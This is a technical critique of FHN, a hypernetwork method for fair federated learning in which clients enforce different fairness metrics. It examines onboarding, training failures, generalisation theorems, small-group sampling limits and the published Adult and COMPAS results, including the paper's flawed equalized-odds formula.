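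Zhang and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on image data from 80 clients and then fitted embeddings for 20 new ones, which soon reached accuracy similar to the original clients'. Shamsian and colleagues also used image data, with 90 original clients and 10 new ones. They found that accuracy tended to be lower for new clients whose mix of classes was less like that of any original client.

Carey and colleagues also used 90 original clients and 10 new ones. They reduced local training to 10 steps and gave the new clients 500 rounds in total. FHN's experiments used only demographic parity and equalized odds, with gender as the only attribute, so they don't show what happens when a new client uses a metric or an attribute that the hypernetwork wasn't trained on.

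If no embedding gives an acceptable model, the client can take the closest model and continue training it locally under its own constraints. The federation could also unfreeze φ and retrain it with all clients, who would then have to recheck their models. *Onboarding Without Forgetting* (2026) describes a compromise for clients that join in batches. The hypernetwork continues to train, and each batch of clients gets its own mask, a set of numbers that multiplies the generated weights.

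The procedure also requires labelled data, as *Late to the Party* (2024) points out. Even a client that wants demographic parity, a constraint that can be computed without true labels, needs them for its prediction loss.

If a new client's description is calculated from its data, the client may not need labels. In *Privacy-Aligned Personalized Federated Learning with Compact Adaptation and Variable-Length Gaussian Communication* (Xu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026), a new client sends simple statistics from 333 unlabelled records once, with random noise added to protect individual records. The server then generates the client's model with no further training. On CIFAR-10, at one of the weaker privacy settings, accuracy was 48.8% for new clients and 50.7% for the original ones. Both figures are low because the method also adds noise during training. With FHN, such a client would also have to send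 its fairness metric, and it would still need labels to check the model's accuracy.

### How training fails and how to notice

Some failures come from programming errors or bad settings, and the training logs usually show them:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each client's loss falls during its turn but is higher when its next turn starts | Wrong sign in the server's update | Regenerate the model after an update and check that it has moved towards θᵢ′ |
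| Results are the same with and without constraints | Multipliers stay at zero, or restart every turn | Record λᵢ at the start and end of each turn |
| Multipliers stay at their limit and accuracy keeps falling | The tolerance is too strict, or the constraints conflict | Repeat the base-rate check, then loosen a tolerance |
| The gap swings from one side of the tolerance to the other | The multiplier's step size is too large | Reduce ηλ or add damping |
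| One client gets worse whenever another has had a turn | Clients pull φ in different directions | Reduce α or use longer embeddings |

The last row follows from sharing φ. In the one-parameter example, raising φ from 1 to 1.1 helped the client whose embedding was 2. The same change would move the model of a second client, with an embedding of 3, from 3 to 3.3, whether or not that helped the second client. That client can adjust its embedding on its next turn, but in a federation of 100 clients that may be about 100 rounds away.

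Small batches make a client's fairness measurements noisy. Suppose a fifth of a client's records are women and two-fifths of those women have a positive label. A batch of 64 then contains about five women with a positive label. If the model's true positive rate for women is 70%, the standard error of the estimate from one batch is about 0.2, which is twenty times the tolerance of 0.01 that Carey and colleagues set for equalized odds, so the multipliers would respond mostly to chance. Some batches may contain no women with a positive label, which leaves the rate undefined. A client with a few thousand records can avoid both problems by using all of them each time it updates its multipliers.

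A model can have a fairness gap of zero because it selects nobody, which makes its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate zero for every group. Carey and colleagues found gaps of exactly zero at a few clients of the methods they compared with FHN, and explain that these clients had no true positives. This could also happen to FHN's clients, because they train with the same kind of local constraint. Every client should check its overall selection rate and true positive rate as well as its fairness gap.

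The hypernetwork may also give every client almost the same model, which is effectively a return to a shared one. Shamsian and colleagues tested for a similar problem by having each of ten clients keep its own final layer and use the rest of another client's network. Accuracy changed considerably for most of these swaps, so the hypernetwork had produced different networks, although a few pairs of clients could swap with little loss.

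The equivalent test for FHN is to run Northfield's model on Ribera's data and Ribera's model on Northfield's data. If neither the accuracy nor the fairness gaps change, the models are probably not adapted to the two clients' constraints. This isn't a problem if a shared model satisfies both clients, but then they don't need a hypernetwork.

Finally, a client can measure fairness on a different model from the one it will use. Local training enforces the constraint on θᵢ′, but the server then moves the hypernetwork only part of the way towards θᵢ′. In the one-parameter example, the client trained its model to 2.5, but the hypernetwork next generated 2.255. A model that meets the tolerance at 2.5 may not meet it at 2.255, and other clients' turns can change the generated model again before training ends. A client that plans to use the model from the server should measure that model after the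 last round. If it misses the tolerance, the client can do a last round of local training, keep the resulting model and measure it.

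## Does the generalisation guarantee survive mixed constraints?

A client's model may be less accurate and less fair on new people than on the records it was trained on. Theorem 1 in *Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks* limits how far the prediction loss on new records can differ from the training loss under pFedHN. Carey and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers FHN, whichever fairness metric each client chooses. They are right about the prediction loss, but the theorem does not guarantee that a client's fairness constraint will hold on new data.

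### How many records pFedHN needs

Theorem 1 concerns m, the number of training records per client. Suppose there are n clients, each embedding has k numbers and the hypernetwork has N parameters. The theorem requires:

m ≥ C × (k + N/n) × (1/ε²) × log( RL(Lₕ + Lᵥ) / (εδ) )

If every client has that many records, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on new records is within ε of the loss on the training records, when both are averaged over all clients. C is an unspecified constant, and R limits the size of the parameters and embeddings. L, Lₕ and Lᵥ are Lipschitz constants. L limits how fast the loss can change with a client's weights, while Lₕ and Lᵥ limit how fast those weights can change with the hypernetwork's parameters and the embedding, respectively. The formula in the paper's main text is missing the ε inside the logarithm, which the appendix corrects.

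The term k + N/n is the number of parameters the federation has to learn, divided by the number of clients. The federation learns n embeddings of k numbers each and N shared hypernetwork parameters, or nk + N numbers in all. The clients' combined records must grow in proportion to that total, so each client's share grows in proportion to k + N/n. With more clients, each needs to supply less data for learning the hypernetwork, but still enough for its own embedding. This saving disappears if every client has its own hypernetwork, as in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, where a similar theorem does not divide the hypernetwork's size by the number of clients.

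The formula requires far too much data to certify a real system. In the previous section's example, a hypernetwork for client networks with 10,000 weights had about a million parameters. With four clients, k + N/n is then about 250,000. For ε = 0.05, each client would need about 100 million records, even before including the constant and the logarithm. Adult, the larger of Carey and colleagues' two datasets, has about 41,000 usable records in total.

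By the same kind of count, a client training alone has only 10,000 numbers to learn, so the hypernetwork would start to help at about 100 clients. In practice it helped with only ten. Shamsian and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pFedHN with ten clients and 86.5% for local-only training. They also tried to reduce Lₕ by limiting how strongly each layer of the hypernetwork could amplify its input. This made almost no difference with ten clients and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.3% with 100. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it predicts little about a particular federation.

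### The idea behind the theorem

The proof relies on *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000), which analyses how a learner can use several related tasks to narrow down the models worth considering. In one of the paper's examples, each task is to recognise a different handwritten character. Correcting small rotations helps with every character, so a learner that has seen many characters can discover this step and then needs fewer examples of each.

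In Baxter's terms, a hypothesis space is a set of candidate models, and the learner chooses one space from a family of them. In pFedHN, each setting of the hypernetwork's parameters φ defines a hypothesis space containing every model the hypernetwork can generate as the embedding varies. Training chooses the space by fitting φ and chooses each client's model within it by fitting that client's embedding.

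Baxter proves separate results for new examples of the tasks used in training and for new tasks. The result for new tasks requires enough tasks as well as enough examples of each, and assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Theorem 1 uses the result for existing tasks, so it covers new patients at a hospital that took part in training, but not a hospital that joins later. Carey and colleagues nevertheless present their analysis as explaining why FHN generalises to new clients.

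### Carey and colleagues' argument

Carey and colleagues assume that every model has a degree of complexity, such as its number of features or the degree of a polynomial, and that a hypothesis space can be limited to models with complexity of at most r. They argue that if all clients use the same network design and loss, adding a linear fairness constraint does not change that complexity, whether the constraint is for demographic parity, equalized odds or another metric. They conclude that the hypernetwork can still find a hypothesis space that suits every client, and that Theorem 1 "holds as written".

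The guarantee partly survives mixed constraints. Constraints affect which models training selects, but they don't change k, N or the set of models the hypernetwork can produce. Theorem 1 applies to every setting of φ and the embeddings at once, so it applies to whichever setting FHN reaches. If the theorem's conditions hold, the ordinary prediction loss on new records will be close to the training loss even when clients enforce different fairness metrics.

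The theorem does not guarantee that the hypernetwork will find a space that suits every client. As Baxter points out, a result of this kind shows only that training loss and true loss are close, and both could be high. The theorem can hold even if the hypernetwork cannot produce a good model for the only client with an unusual constraint.

### Why the theorem does not cover fairness

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* that a limit on prediction error does not limit the fairness gap. Suppose qualified women are 2% of a client's records. If the model selects all of them in the training data but only half of them in new data, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, while their true positive rate falls by 50 points.

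This kind of overfitting occurs in practice. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, which is also one of FHN's test cases. Ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness all produced models that were less fair on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training records. In some cases, this gap was twice as large with a fairness method as with ordinary training.

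Theorem 1 does not directly apply to FHN's combined loss, which is the prediction loss plus the fairness penalty, because the theorem requires a loss that is an average over individual records and the penalty depends on averages within groups. Agarwal and colleagues show how to convert the penalty into an average over records by weighting each person's decision by the multiplier divided by the group's share of the records. These weights become very large when the group is small and the multiplier is high.

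Suppose women are a fifth of a client's records and 40% of each sex is qualified. Qualified women are then 8% of the records, and qualified people of both sexes are 40%. FHN's tolerance of 0.01 allows multipliers of up to B = 100. If the row that stops women's true positive rate from being too low has that multiplier, rejecting one more qualified woman adds this much to her record's loss:

100 × (1/0.08 − 1/0.40) = 1,000

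An ordinary mistake adds 1. Baxter's result assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the client would have to divide the combined loss by at least 1,000. To keep the original difference within ε, it would have to keep the rescaled difference within ε/1,000. The number of records needed grows with 1/ε², so the client would need at least a million times as many. The multipliers also raise the Lipschitz constant L, but this matters much less because L is inside a logarithm. Carey and colleagues do not report how large their multipliers became, so the actual increase in records could be much smaller.

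The theorem also requires the loss to be fixed in advance, but in FHN the loss depends on the training data, because FHN adjusts the multipliers to that data and the client estimates each group's share from it. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) avoids the problem of estimated shares by assuming that the true shares are known. Even then, it finds that a small parity gap in the training sample carries over to the population only if neither group's share is close to zero and the model has not adapted too closely to the sample.

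Even a valid limit on the combined loss would not show that the constraint holds on new data. When a model meets its tolerance in training, its multipliers can fall to zero, which removes the fairness penalty from the loss. For example, Ribera's model might have an equalized-odds gap of 0.04 in training, within its tolerance of 0.05. If its multipliers are zero and the gap rises to 0.20 on new applicants, the penalty stays at zero, so the combined loss may not change.

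Averaging over clients can also hide a large increase in one client's loss. With 100 clients and ε = 0.01, the average could stay within the limit even if one client's loss were almost 1 higher and the others were unchanged. The limit would then hold for most clients individually, but not for that client's applicants.

### The smallest group sets the limit

A client's fairness measurements can only be as precise as its smallest relevant group allows. Suppose a client has 40 qualified women and its model selects 28 of them, a true positive rate of 70%. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the true rate, gives a 95% margin of:

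√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 40) ) ≈ 0.21

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 91%, and this range would be the same even if the client had 100,000 other records. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 qualified women, and a margin of 0.01, the size of FHN's tolerance for equalized odds, requires about 18,400. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but even the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.14 for 40 women.

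The margin for a gap is wider because both groups' rates are uncertain. Suppose the client also has 400 qualified men. To be 95% confident about both rates at once, it can use a 97.5% margin for each, which is 0.23 for women and 0.07 for men. With a measured gap of 0.02, the true gap could then be more than 0.30.

These margins apply to a model that was fixed before anyone looked at the data from the 40 women. If the client trained on the same data, the model may have adapted to it, and a valid margin would have to be wider.

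Several published guarantees depend on group sizes in this way. In Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee, the sampling term for the classifier's error typically shrinks with the square root of the total number of records, while the term for each fairness constraint shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the relevant group. Laakom and colleagues' limit for demographic parity grows with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. With 2,000 records, this sum is nearly three times as large for a split of 1,800 and 200 as for an even split.

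Guarantees for federated learning also depend on how much data each group has. *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (2022) limits each group's average loss. The violation of that limit on new data is at most the violation in training plus a sampling term, and the guarantee is weaker for groups with less data. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of *FedFACT* that adjusts decisions after training, and their bound depends on the size of the smallest group at any client.

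### What a sound guarantee could look like

These results suggest how to extend Theorem 1 to FHN. The analysis below is not a published theorem, and its details would need to be checked in a full proof.

1. **Separate the groups.** Take one average that a constraint uses, such as qualified women's average score. Treat each client's qualified women as a sample of their own, and treat their scores, which already lie between 0 and 1, as the loss. Baxter's result then applies, with the number of qualified women in place of m.
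2. **Cover all the averages together.** Demographic parity and equalized odds for two groups use nine averages in total. Allow each one a failure probability of δ/9, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ.
3. **Combine them into constraints.** Each row compares two averages. If both are within ε of their true values, a row that met its tolerance c in training is at most c + 2ε on new data.

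If g is the smallest number of people that any client has in any of these groups, the requirement becomes:

g ≥ C × (k + N/n) × (1/ε²) × log( 9RL(Lₕ + Lᵥ) / (εδ) )

Here L measures how fast the scores change with a client's weights, so the multipliers no longer matter. A large B can even help, because it tightens Agarwal and colleagues' bound on constraint violation.

Mixing metrics weakens the guarantee only slightly in this version, because the extra averages only increase a number inside the logarithm. This supports Carey and colleagues' view that clients can choose different metrics, though not for the reason they give. The main difficulty is finding enough people in the smallest group.

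The formula would still require more data than FHN's datasets provide, and it would cover average scores but not yes-or-no decisions. Like Theorem 1, it would apply only to averages over clients. A single client can get a much more practical guarantee by testing its finished model on records it kept out of training and calculating a margin for each group, as in the example with 40 women.

### FHN's test on new clients

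Carey and colleagues also tested their theoretical claim in their experiment with 90 original clients and ten new ones. Each client had between 100 and 4,000 records. They drew each client's share of negative labels from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions between 0 and 1. For the original clients they used Beta(0.5, 0.5), which often gives a client mostly one label. For the new clients they tried five versions, ranging from one that gives almost every client mostly one label to one that gives most clients a fairly balanced mix.

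Average accuracy for new clients was always within 0.0504 of the average for the original clients, and the average fairness gaps were within 0.04. The differences did not consistently rise or fall as the new clients' label shares moved further from those of the nearest original client. Carey and colleagues conclude that FHN generalises well to new clients.

The experiment shows that a hypernetwork trained with mixed metrics can produce models for newcomers that are about as good, on average, as those of the original clients. But it was unlikely to reveal a trend with distance. With only two labels, the distance between two clients is the difference in their shares of negative labels. Ninety clients drawn from Beta(0.5, 0.5) cover the range from 0 to 1 so densely that a newcomer's nearest neighbour is, on average, less than one percentage point away. The pFedHN experiment in which accuracy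 tended to fall with distance used ten classes, which allows much larger differences.

Some of the original clients were also easy cases. Under Beta(0.5, 0.5), about 29% of clients have at least 95% of their records in one class. For these clients, a model that always predicts that class has at least 95% accuracy and a fairness gap of zero, even though it has learned nothing about the people in the data. The most one-sided version of the new clients included even more of these cases.

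The experiment also does not show that new clients met their constraints. It compares new clients with original ones, so a small difference is reassuring only if the original clients were fair. A difference of 0.04 is also four times FHN's usual tolerance of 0.01, and an average over ten new clients can hide a large gap for one of them.

Results for pFedHN itself are a reason for caution. *PeFLL* (Scott, Zakerinia and Lampert, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 90 original clients and ten new ones. Accuracy was 87.8% for the original clients but only 63.3% for the new ones, which would have reached 81.6% by training alone. The gap was much smaller on a handwriting dataset with 3,237 original clients, where accuracy was 83.8% for the original clients and 82.5% for the new ones.

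In Scott and colleagues' own method, PeFLL, a second network calculates each client's embedding from its data. PeFLL reached 89.3% for the new CIFAR-10 clients and, unlike FHN, has a theorem that bounds the expected loss for future clients. The theorem does not include fairness constraints, and it assumes that future clients come from the same distribution as the original ones. A new client with a different kind of constraint, such as Calder, would not meet that assumption.

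## What the tests show with non-IID data and mixed constraints

No theorem guarantees that FHN's clients will meet their fairness constraints on new data, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Carey and colleagues tested it with four clients, two enforcing demographic parity and two enforcing equalized odds. In another experiment, they increased the number of clients from 10 to 100.

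### The four-client experiment

Carey and colleagues divided the census records in Adult by employment (government or private sector) and the defendants in COMPAS by age (31 and under, or over 31). Two clients shared each part, so each dataset had four clients, all of which measured fairness between women and men.

The paper doesn't specify which clients enforced which metric in the mixed run, but the reported averages imply it. On Adult, FHN's equalized-odds gaps at the four clients were 0.0144, 0.0238, 0.1344 and 0.0205, and the reported average of 0.0222 is the mean for clients 2 and 4 only. The average demographic-parity gap, 0.0403, is the mean for clients 1 and 3 only. The same pattern holds for every method on both datasets, so clients 1 and 3 enforced demographic parity and clients 2 and 4 enforced equalized odds.

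The COMPAS accuracies correspond to test sets of 242, 242, 222 and 220 people, which suggests that clients 1 and 2 came from one age group and clients 3 and 4 from the other. If so, each age group would have been split between two clients, one for each fairness metric. This design is useful because the clients in a pair have data on similar people and differ mainly in the metric they enforce.

### The methods that FHN competed with

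Carey and colleagues compared FHN with three alternatives. In local-only training (DFL in their tables), each client trains alone under its own constraint, so the other clients' choice of metric can't affect its result.

In FedAvg with local constraints (FFLvFA), each client trains under its own constraint and the server averages the weights into one shared model. The idea comes from *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* by Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), who wanted a single model that was fair across the whole federation. In a simplified setting with demographic parity, they show that this method is equivalent to finding the most accurate classifier that meets every client's constraint. Under certain conditions, the method can be fairer than combining the votes of separately trained fair models. But if group proportions differ between clients, on some datasets it can't be as fair as a model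 trained on pooled data.

Zeng and colleagues didn't study mixed metrics, but their result suggests that base rates would create a conflict for the shared classifier. It would have to satisfy demographic parity at clients 1 and 3 and equalized odds at clients 2 and 4, although the clients in each pair have similar people.

FairFed, from Ezzeldin, He and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, also produces one shared model, but it changes how much each client counts in the average. Client k's weight is proportional to:

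nₖ × exp(−β |Fₖ − F|)

Here nₖ is the number of records the client has, Fₖ is its local fairness gap and F is the global gap. The server scales the weights so that they add up to one. It can calculate F from summary figures that the clients send, without seeing their records. The setting β controls how strongly fairness affects the weights, and with β = 0 the method is ordinary FedAvg.

Suppose three clients of equal size have gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and the global gap is 0.10. With β = 1, their weights are 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, which is close to a plain average. With β = 20, they are 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, so the third client has almost no influence.

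The rule gives more weight to clients whose gaps are close to the global gap, even when other clients are fairer. If the global gap were 0.20, a client with no gap would get less weight than an equally large client with a gap of 0.20. The rule also requires all clients to report the same metric, because subtracting a global equalized-odds gap from a local demographic-parity gap has no clear meaning. Carey and colleagues don't say which metric they used for F in the mixed runs. Ezzeldin and colleagues suggested that clients could use different debiasing methods with FairFed, but left testing this to future work.

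### Did FHN do best?

These are the published averages for the mixed runs. Each gap is averaged over the two clients that enforced that metric.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Adult equalized-odds gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS parity gap | COMPAS equalized-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHN | 0.7917 | 0.0403 | 0.0222 | 0.6663 | 0.1170 | 0.0707 |
| Local-only training | 0.7872 | 0.0466 | 0.0173 | 0.6011 | 0.0539 | 0.0545 |
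| FedAvg with local constraints | 0.8267 | 0.1039 | 0.0751 | 0.6458 | 0.3009 | 0.2559 |
| FairFed | 0.7406 | 0.0671 | 0.0314 | 0.6544 | 0.2539 | 0.1469 |

Carey and colleagues conclude that FHN performed best overall and "achieved the highest accuracy" on both datasets. The accuracy claim is wrong for Adult, where FedAvg with local constraints was 3.5 percentage points more accurate, although its fairness gaps were about three times as large as FHN's.

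Their abstract makes a narrower claim, that FHN outperforms the other federated methods when clients use different metrics. This is closer to the evidence, since FHN beat FairFed on all six measures and FedAvg on all but accuracy on Adult. But the claim doesn't cover local-only training, which isn't a federated method, and that comparison matters most to a client deciding whether to join.

On Adult, local-only training was somewhat more accurate than FHN, and their average fairness gaps were similar. FHN appears slightly more accurate only because the two averages use different formulas. The figure for local-only training is a plain mean of the four clients' accuracies, while the figures for the other methods give larger clients more weight. With a plain mean for both, accuracy is 0.787 for local-only training and 0.783 for FHN. With size weights for both, it is about 0.803 for local-only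 training and 0.792 for FHN.

When no client enforced fairness on Adult, local-only training was still more accurate than FHN at all four clients, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, so FHN's lower accuracy there did not come from the constraints. Carey and colleagues describe the methods as on par in that run, but a bank with enough data of its own would probably care about a loss of that size.

FHN's best result was on COMPAS, where its average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than that of local-only training. FHN predicted correctly for 617 of 926 people, compared with 555 for local-only training. Clients 1 and 3, which enforced demographic parity, accounted for 55 of the 62 extra correct predictions.

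The results for individual clients show where FHN helped:

| Client and metric | FHN accuracy | Local-only accuracy | FHN gap | Local-only gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult 1, parity | 0.736 | 0.775 | 0.059 | 0.093 |
| Adult 2, equalized odds | 0.806 | 0.753 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Adult 3, parity | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| Adult 4, equalized odds | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
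| COMPAS 1, parity | 0.649 | 0.492 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS 2, equalized odds | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.004 | 0.109 |
| COMPAS 3, parity | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.164 | 0.046 |
| COMPAS 4, equalized odds | 0.714 | 0.682 | 0.138 | 0.000 |

FHN had a clear advantage at the first two COMPAS clients. At client 1, its accuracy was nearly 16 points higher with almost the same gap, and at client 2, its gap was far smaller with the same accuracy. FHN also did well at Adult's second client. Local-only training was better on both measures at Adult's third and fourth clients. At the other three clients, the more accurate method was less fair.

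The zero gap at the fourth COMPAS client is misleading. Under local-only training, both of its fairness gaps were exactly zero, almost certainly because the model gave every defendant the same prediction. FHN's model for that client distinguished between defendants, but unevenly for men and women.

### What happens when other clients change their metric

Comparing FHN with other methods doesn't isolate the effect of mixing metrics. A better test is to take the clients that enforce one metric and check whether their gaps grow when the remaining clients switch to another. Carey and colleagues also ran every method with demographic parity at all four clients and with equalized odds at all four, so their client-level results allow this comparison:

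| Method and dataset | Parity gap at clients 1 and 3, same metric everywhere | Mixed metrics | Equalized-odds gap at clients 2 and 4, same metric everywhere | Mixed metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHN, Adult | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| FedAvg, Adult | 0.049 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| FHN, COMPAS | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| FedAvg, COMPAS | 0.181 | 0.301 | 0.126 | 0.256 |

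Under FedAvg, all four gaps grew to between 1.6 and 2.1 times their previous size, although the clients with those gaps hadn't changed their constraints. Under FHN, both gaps on Adult stayed almost the same, while on COMPAS one grew and the other shrank. The COMPAS figure of 0.181 for FedAvg is the least reliable, because one of the two models behind it gave everyone the same prediction.

This is the best evidence for FHN's central idea. When clients share a model, each is affected by the fairness metrics that others choose, and giving each client its own model largely removes that problem. But local-only training removes it completely, so the evidence supports separate models in general more than hypernetworks in particular.

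Mixing metrics also had little effect on FHN's accuracy. On Adult, accuracy averaged 0.781 when every client used demographic parity, 0.778 when every client used equalized odds and 0.792 with the mixture. On COMPAS, the corresponding figures were 0.677, 0.675 and 0.666.

The constraints clearly worked on Adult. Each client's gap in its own metric was 70% to 84% smaller in FHN's mixed run than in its run without any constraint, and average accuracy didn't fall. On COMPAS, the gaps shrank by 85% and 97% at the first two clients but only 33% and 26% at the other two.

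### Few clients met their tolerances

A smaller gap is better, but each client also had a tolerance c of 0.1 for demographic parity on COMPAS and 0.01 in every other case.

The constraint matrix that FHN takes from Agarwal and colleagues allows a gap of up to 2c between women and men, although a client might expect a limit of c to mean a gap of at most c. The training code probably enforced the 2c limit.

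Out of eight clients across the two datasets, these numbers met each limit in the mixed runs:

| Method | Gap at most c | Gap at most 2c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FHN | 2 | 3 |
| Local-only training | 4 | 6 |
| FedAvg with local constraints | 0 | 3 |
| FairFed | 0 | 1 |

No FHN client on Adult met either limit. Three narrowly missed the looser limit (2c = 0.02), with gaps of 0.0205, 0.0212 and 0.0238, but client 1 had a gap of 0.0593. On COMPAS, clients 1 and 2 met the stricter limit. Client 4 had an equalized odds constraint with a tolerance of 0.01 and ended with a gap of 0.1375, nearly seven times the looser limit.

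Client 3 on COMPAS had a demographic-parity gap of 0.164, which is between c and 2c. Since the matrix allows a gap of 2c only for groups of equal size, client 3 would pass only if neither sex made up more than 61% of its defendants. Carey and colleagues don't report the proportion of men and women for this client.

Sampling error makes some of these conclusions uncertain. Suppose a fifth of client 3's 222 test cases are women and the model flags about 40% of each sex as likely to reoffend. The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.08, so a measured gap of 0.164 wouldn't rule out a true gap below 0.1. Equalized odds also splits each group by outcome, and a test set this small can't show whether a model meets a tolerance of 0.01. On Adult, the narrow misses could also be due to chance, but client 1's gap is harder to explain that way.

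FHN reduced unfairness in most cases but did not reliably produce models that met a client's legal or policy limit. Carey and colleagues describe FHN's gaps as close to zero compared with those of the other methods, but a client with such a limit needs to compare its gap with the limit.

### Comparing accuracy with a constant prediction

A model that predicts the most common label for everyone has no fairness gap, so any fairness method should beat its accuracy. In Adult, 75.2% of people earned $50,000 or less once records with unknown values are left out, according to *uci census codebook*, the notes that Kohavi and Becker supplied with the dataset.

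FHN's average of 79.2% is about four points above the accuracy of always predicting the lower income. FedAvg with local constraints was about seven points above that baseline, and FairFed was about one point below it. This makes FairFed's small fairness gaps on Adult less impressive, because the baseline is slightly more accurate and has no gap on either metric.

The comparison is approximate because Carey and colleagues cleaned the data differently and kept fewer records than the codebook lists, and because the share of high earners may differ between government and private-sector clients. FHN's accuracy at client 1 was 73.6%, below the overall majority rate, but it could still be better than predicting the same outcome for everyone if a larger share of that client's people earned over $50,000.

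On COMPAS, the constant model at client 4 was right for 150 of 220 people (68.2%), and FHN was right for 157. FHN's seven extra correct predictions came with an equalized-odds gap of 0.14, which would be hard to justify to the defendants affected by it. The constant model would be no use to a court either, so neither model seems good enough for that client.

Carey and colleagues attribute zero gaps to an absence of true positives. That explanation fits the 68.2% result if the model predicted that nobody would reoffend. It doesn't fit another run, in which FedAvg enforced demographic parity for every client and client 4 had zero gaps with an accuracy of only 36.4%. That model probably flagged everyone, which would make every reoffender a true positive. The published average accuracy for that run, 0.4806, also doesn't match the mean of the four clients' results, 0.53.

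### The published equalized-odds formula is always zero

Carey and colleagues give this formula for the equalized-odds gap, where FNR is the false negative rate and the subscripts stand for female and male:

EOD = | (FNR_f − FNR_m) + (TPR_f − TPR_m) | / 2

Everyone with a positive label is either a true positive or a false negative, so FNR = 1 − TPR. If women's true positive rate is 0.09 lower than men's, their false negative rate is 0.09 higher. The two differences always cancel, so the formula gives zero for every model, including unfair ones.

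The reported gaps aren't zero, so the code must have used something else. The most likely explanation is that FNR should be FPR, the false positive rate. But even with that correction, the formula adds the differences before it takes the absolute value. Suppose women's true positive rate is 0.10 lower than men's and their false positive rate is 0.10 higher. The model makes more mistakes of both kinds about women, yet the corrected formula still gives zero:

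| −0.10 + 0.10 | / 2 = 0

Averaging the absolute differences would give 0.10. The equalized-odds results are therefore hard to interpret without checking the code. For example, FHN's gap of 0.0039 at the second COMPAS client might reflect nearly equal error rates or two larger differences that cancelled out. If the code averaged absolute differences, the larger difference could be at most 0.0078, still within the tolerance of 0.01.

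The demographic-parity results don't have this problem, because they need only one difference. FairFed's original results aren't comparable with these equalized-odds figures either, because Ezzeldin and colleagues use EOD to mean equal opportunity difference, which covers only the true positive rate.

### The baselines had less training or unsuitable settings

Carey and colleagues trained FairFed for 20 rounds, with one pass over the local data in each, and the other methods for 5,000 rounds. They copied FairFed's settings from its original paper and acknowledge that the short training explains its lower accuracy. On the Adult dataset, the run with mixed constraints took 6 seconds for FairFed and 21 minutes for FHN.

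Carey and colleagues note that FairFed becomes FedAvg when no fairness is enforced, so their two versions of FedAvg should be the same algorithm in the runs without constraints. Yet one reached an accuracy of 0.809 on Adult and the other 0.723. The weighting rule played no part in these runs, so the difference of nearly nine points must come from training settings or implementation.

The number of rounds may not fully explain FairFed's low accuracy. Ezzeldin and colleagues also trained for 20 rounds, using logistic regression, and their FedAvg models reached about 82% accuracy on Adult. They split the data differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop to 72%. Something else in the reimplementation may have lowered FairFed's accuracy.

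The short training may also be why FairFed looks unaffected by mixed metrics. On COMPAS, clients 2, 3 and 4 have the same accuracy and fairness gaps, to four decimal places, in the mixed run as in the run where every client enforced equalized odds. Yet client 3 enforced demographic parity in the mixed run. Either the constraints had almost no influence in 20 rounds, or some results were carried over from one run to the other.

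Carey and colleagues ran local-only training and FedAvg with the settings they chose for FHN. The learning rate may not suit a client that trains alone, because under FHN each client's model restarts from the hypernetwork every round. On COMPAS, client 1's accuracy with local-only training fell from 65.7% without constraints to 49.2% under demographic parity, which is worse than random guessing. This drop could be a sign of unstable training, which a lower learning rate or smaller multipliers might have prevented.

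The running times give another reason to doubt the comparison with local-only training. In the mixed runs, FHN took about 13 times as long as local-only training on both datasets. The methods do the same work in each local step, and FHN adds only one hypernetwork update for every 50 steps. That update seems unlikely to make FHN 13 times slower, so the local-only clients probably took far fewer steps. If so, part of FHN's 6.5-point advantage on COMPAS may come from longer training. Giving each local-only client the same number of steps as in FHN and its own choice of settings would be an easy way to check.

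### One run per result

The main table has no standard deviations, and Carey and colleagues don't describe repeating these runs. A repeat could give a different ranking, because training depends on random starting weights, random batches and, for FHN, a random choice of client in each round.

Some results are hard to explain except by chance. FHN's accuracy at Adult's second client was 76.2% without constraints, 76.6% under demographic parity and 75.9% under equalized odds. In the mixed run, where that client again enforced equalized odds, its accuracy was 80.6%. Nothing in the method predicts a gain of nearly five points, though the client may have benefited from other clients switching to demographic parity. Without that client's improvement, FHN would have compared less favorably with local-only training on Adult.

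On COMPAS, the accuracy differences between the federated methods are also small. Out of 926 people, FHN classified 11 more correctly than FairFed and 19 more than FedAvg. Its 1.2-point lead over FairFed is smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy figure on a test set of that size, which is about 1.5 points. The differences in fairness are much larger and are better evidence for FHN than its lead in accuracy.

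### The data were only mildly non-IID

Dividing people by employment or age makes the clients' data only somewhat different. Both groups of workers and both groups of defendants include men and women, and every client had training examples of both labels. FedAvg's high accuracy on Adult also suggests that one model suited all four clients fairly well. By contrast, in pFedHN's image experiments, where each client had only two of ten classes, FedAvg did far worse than local-only training.

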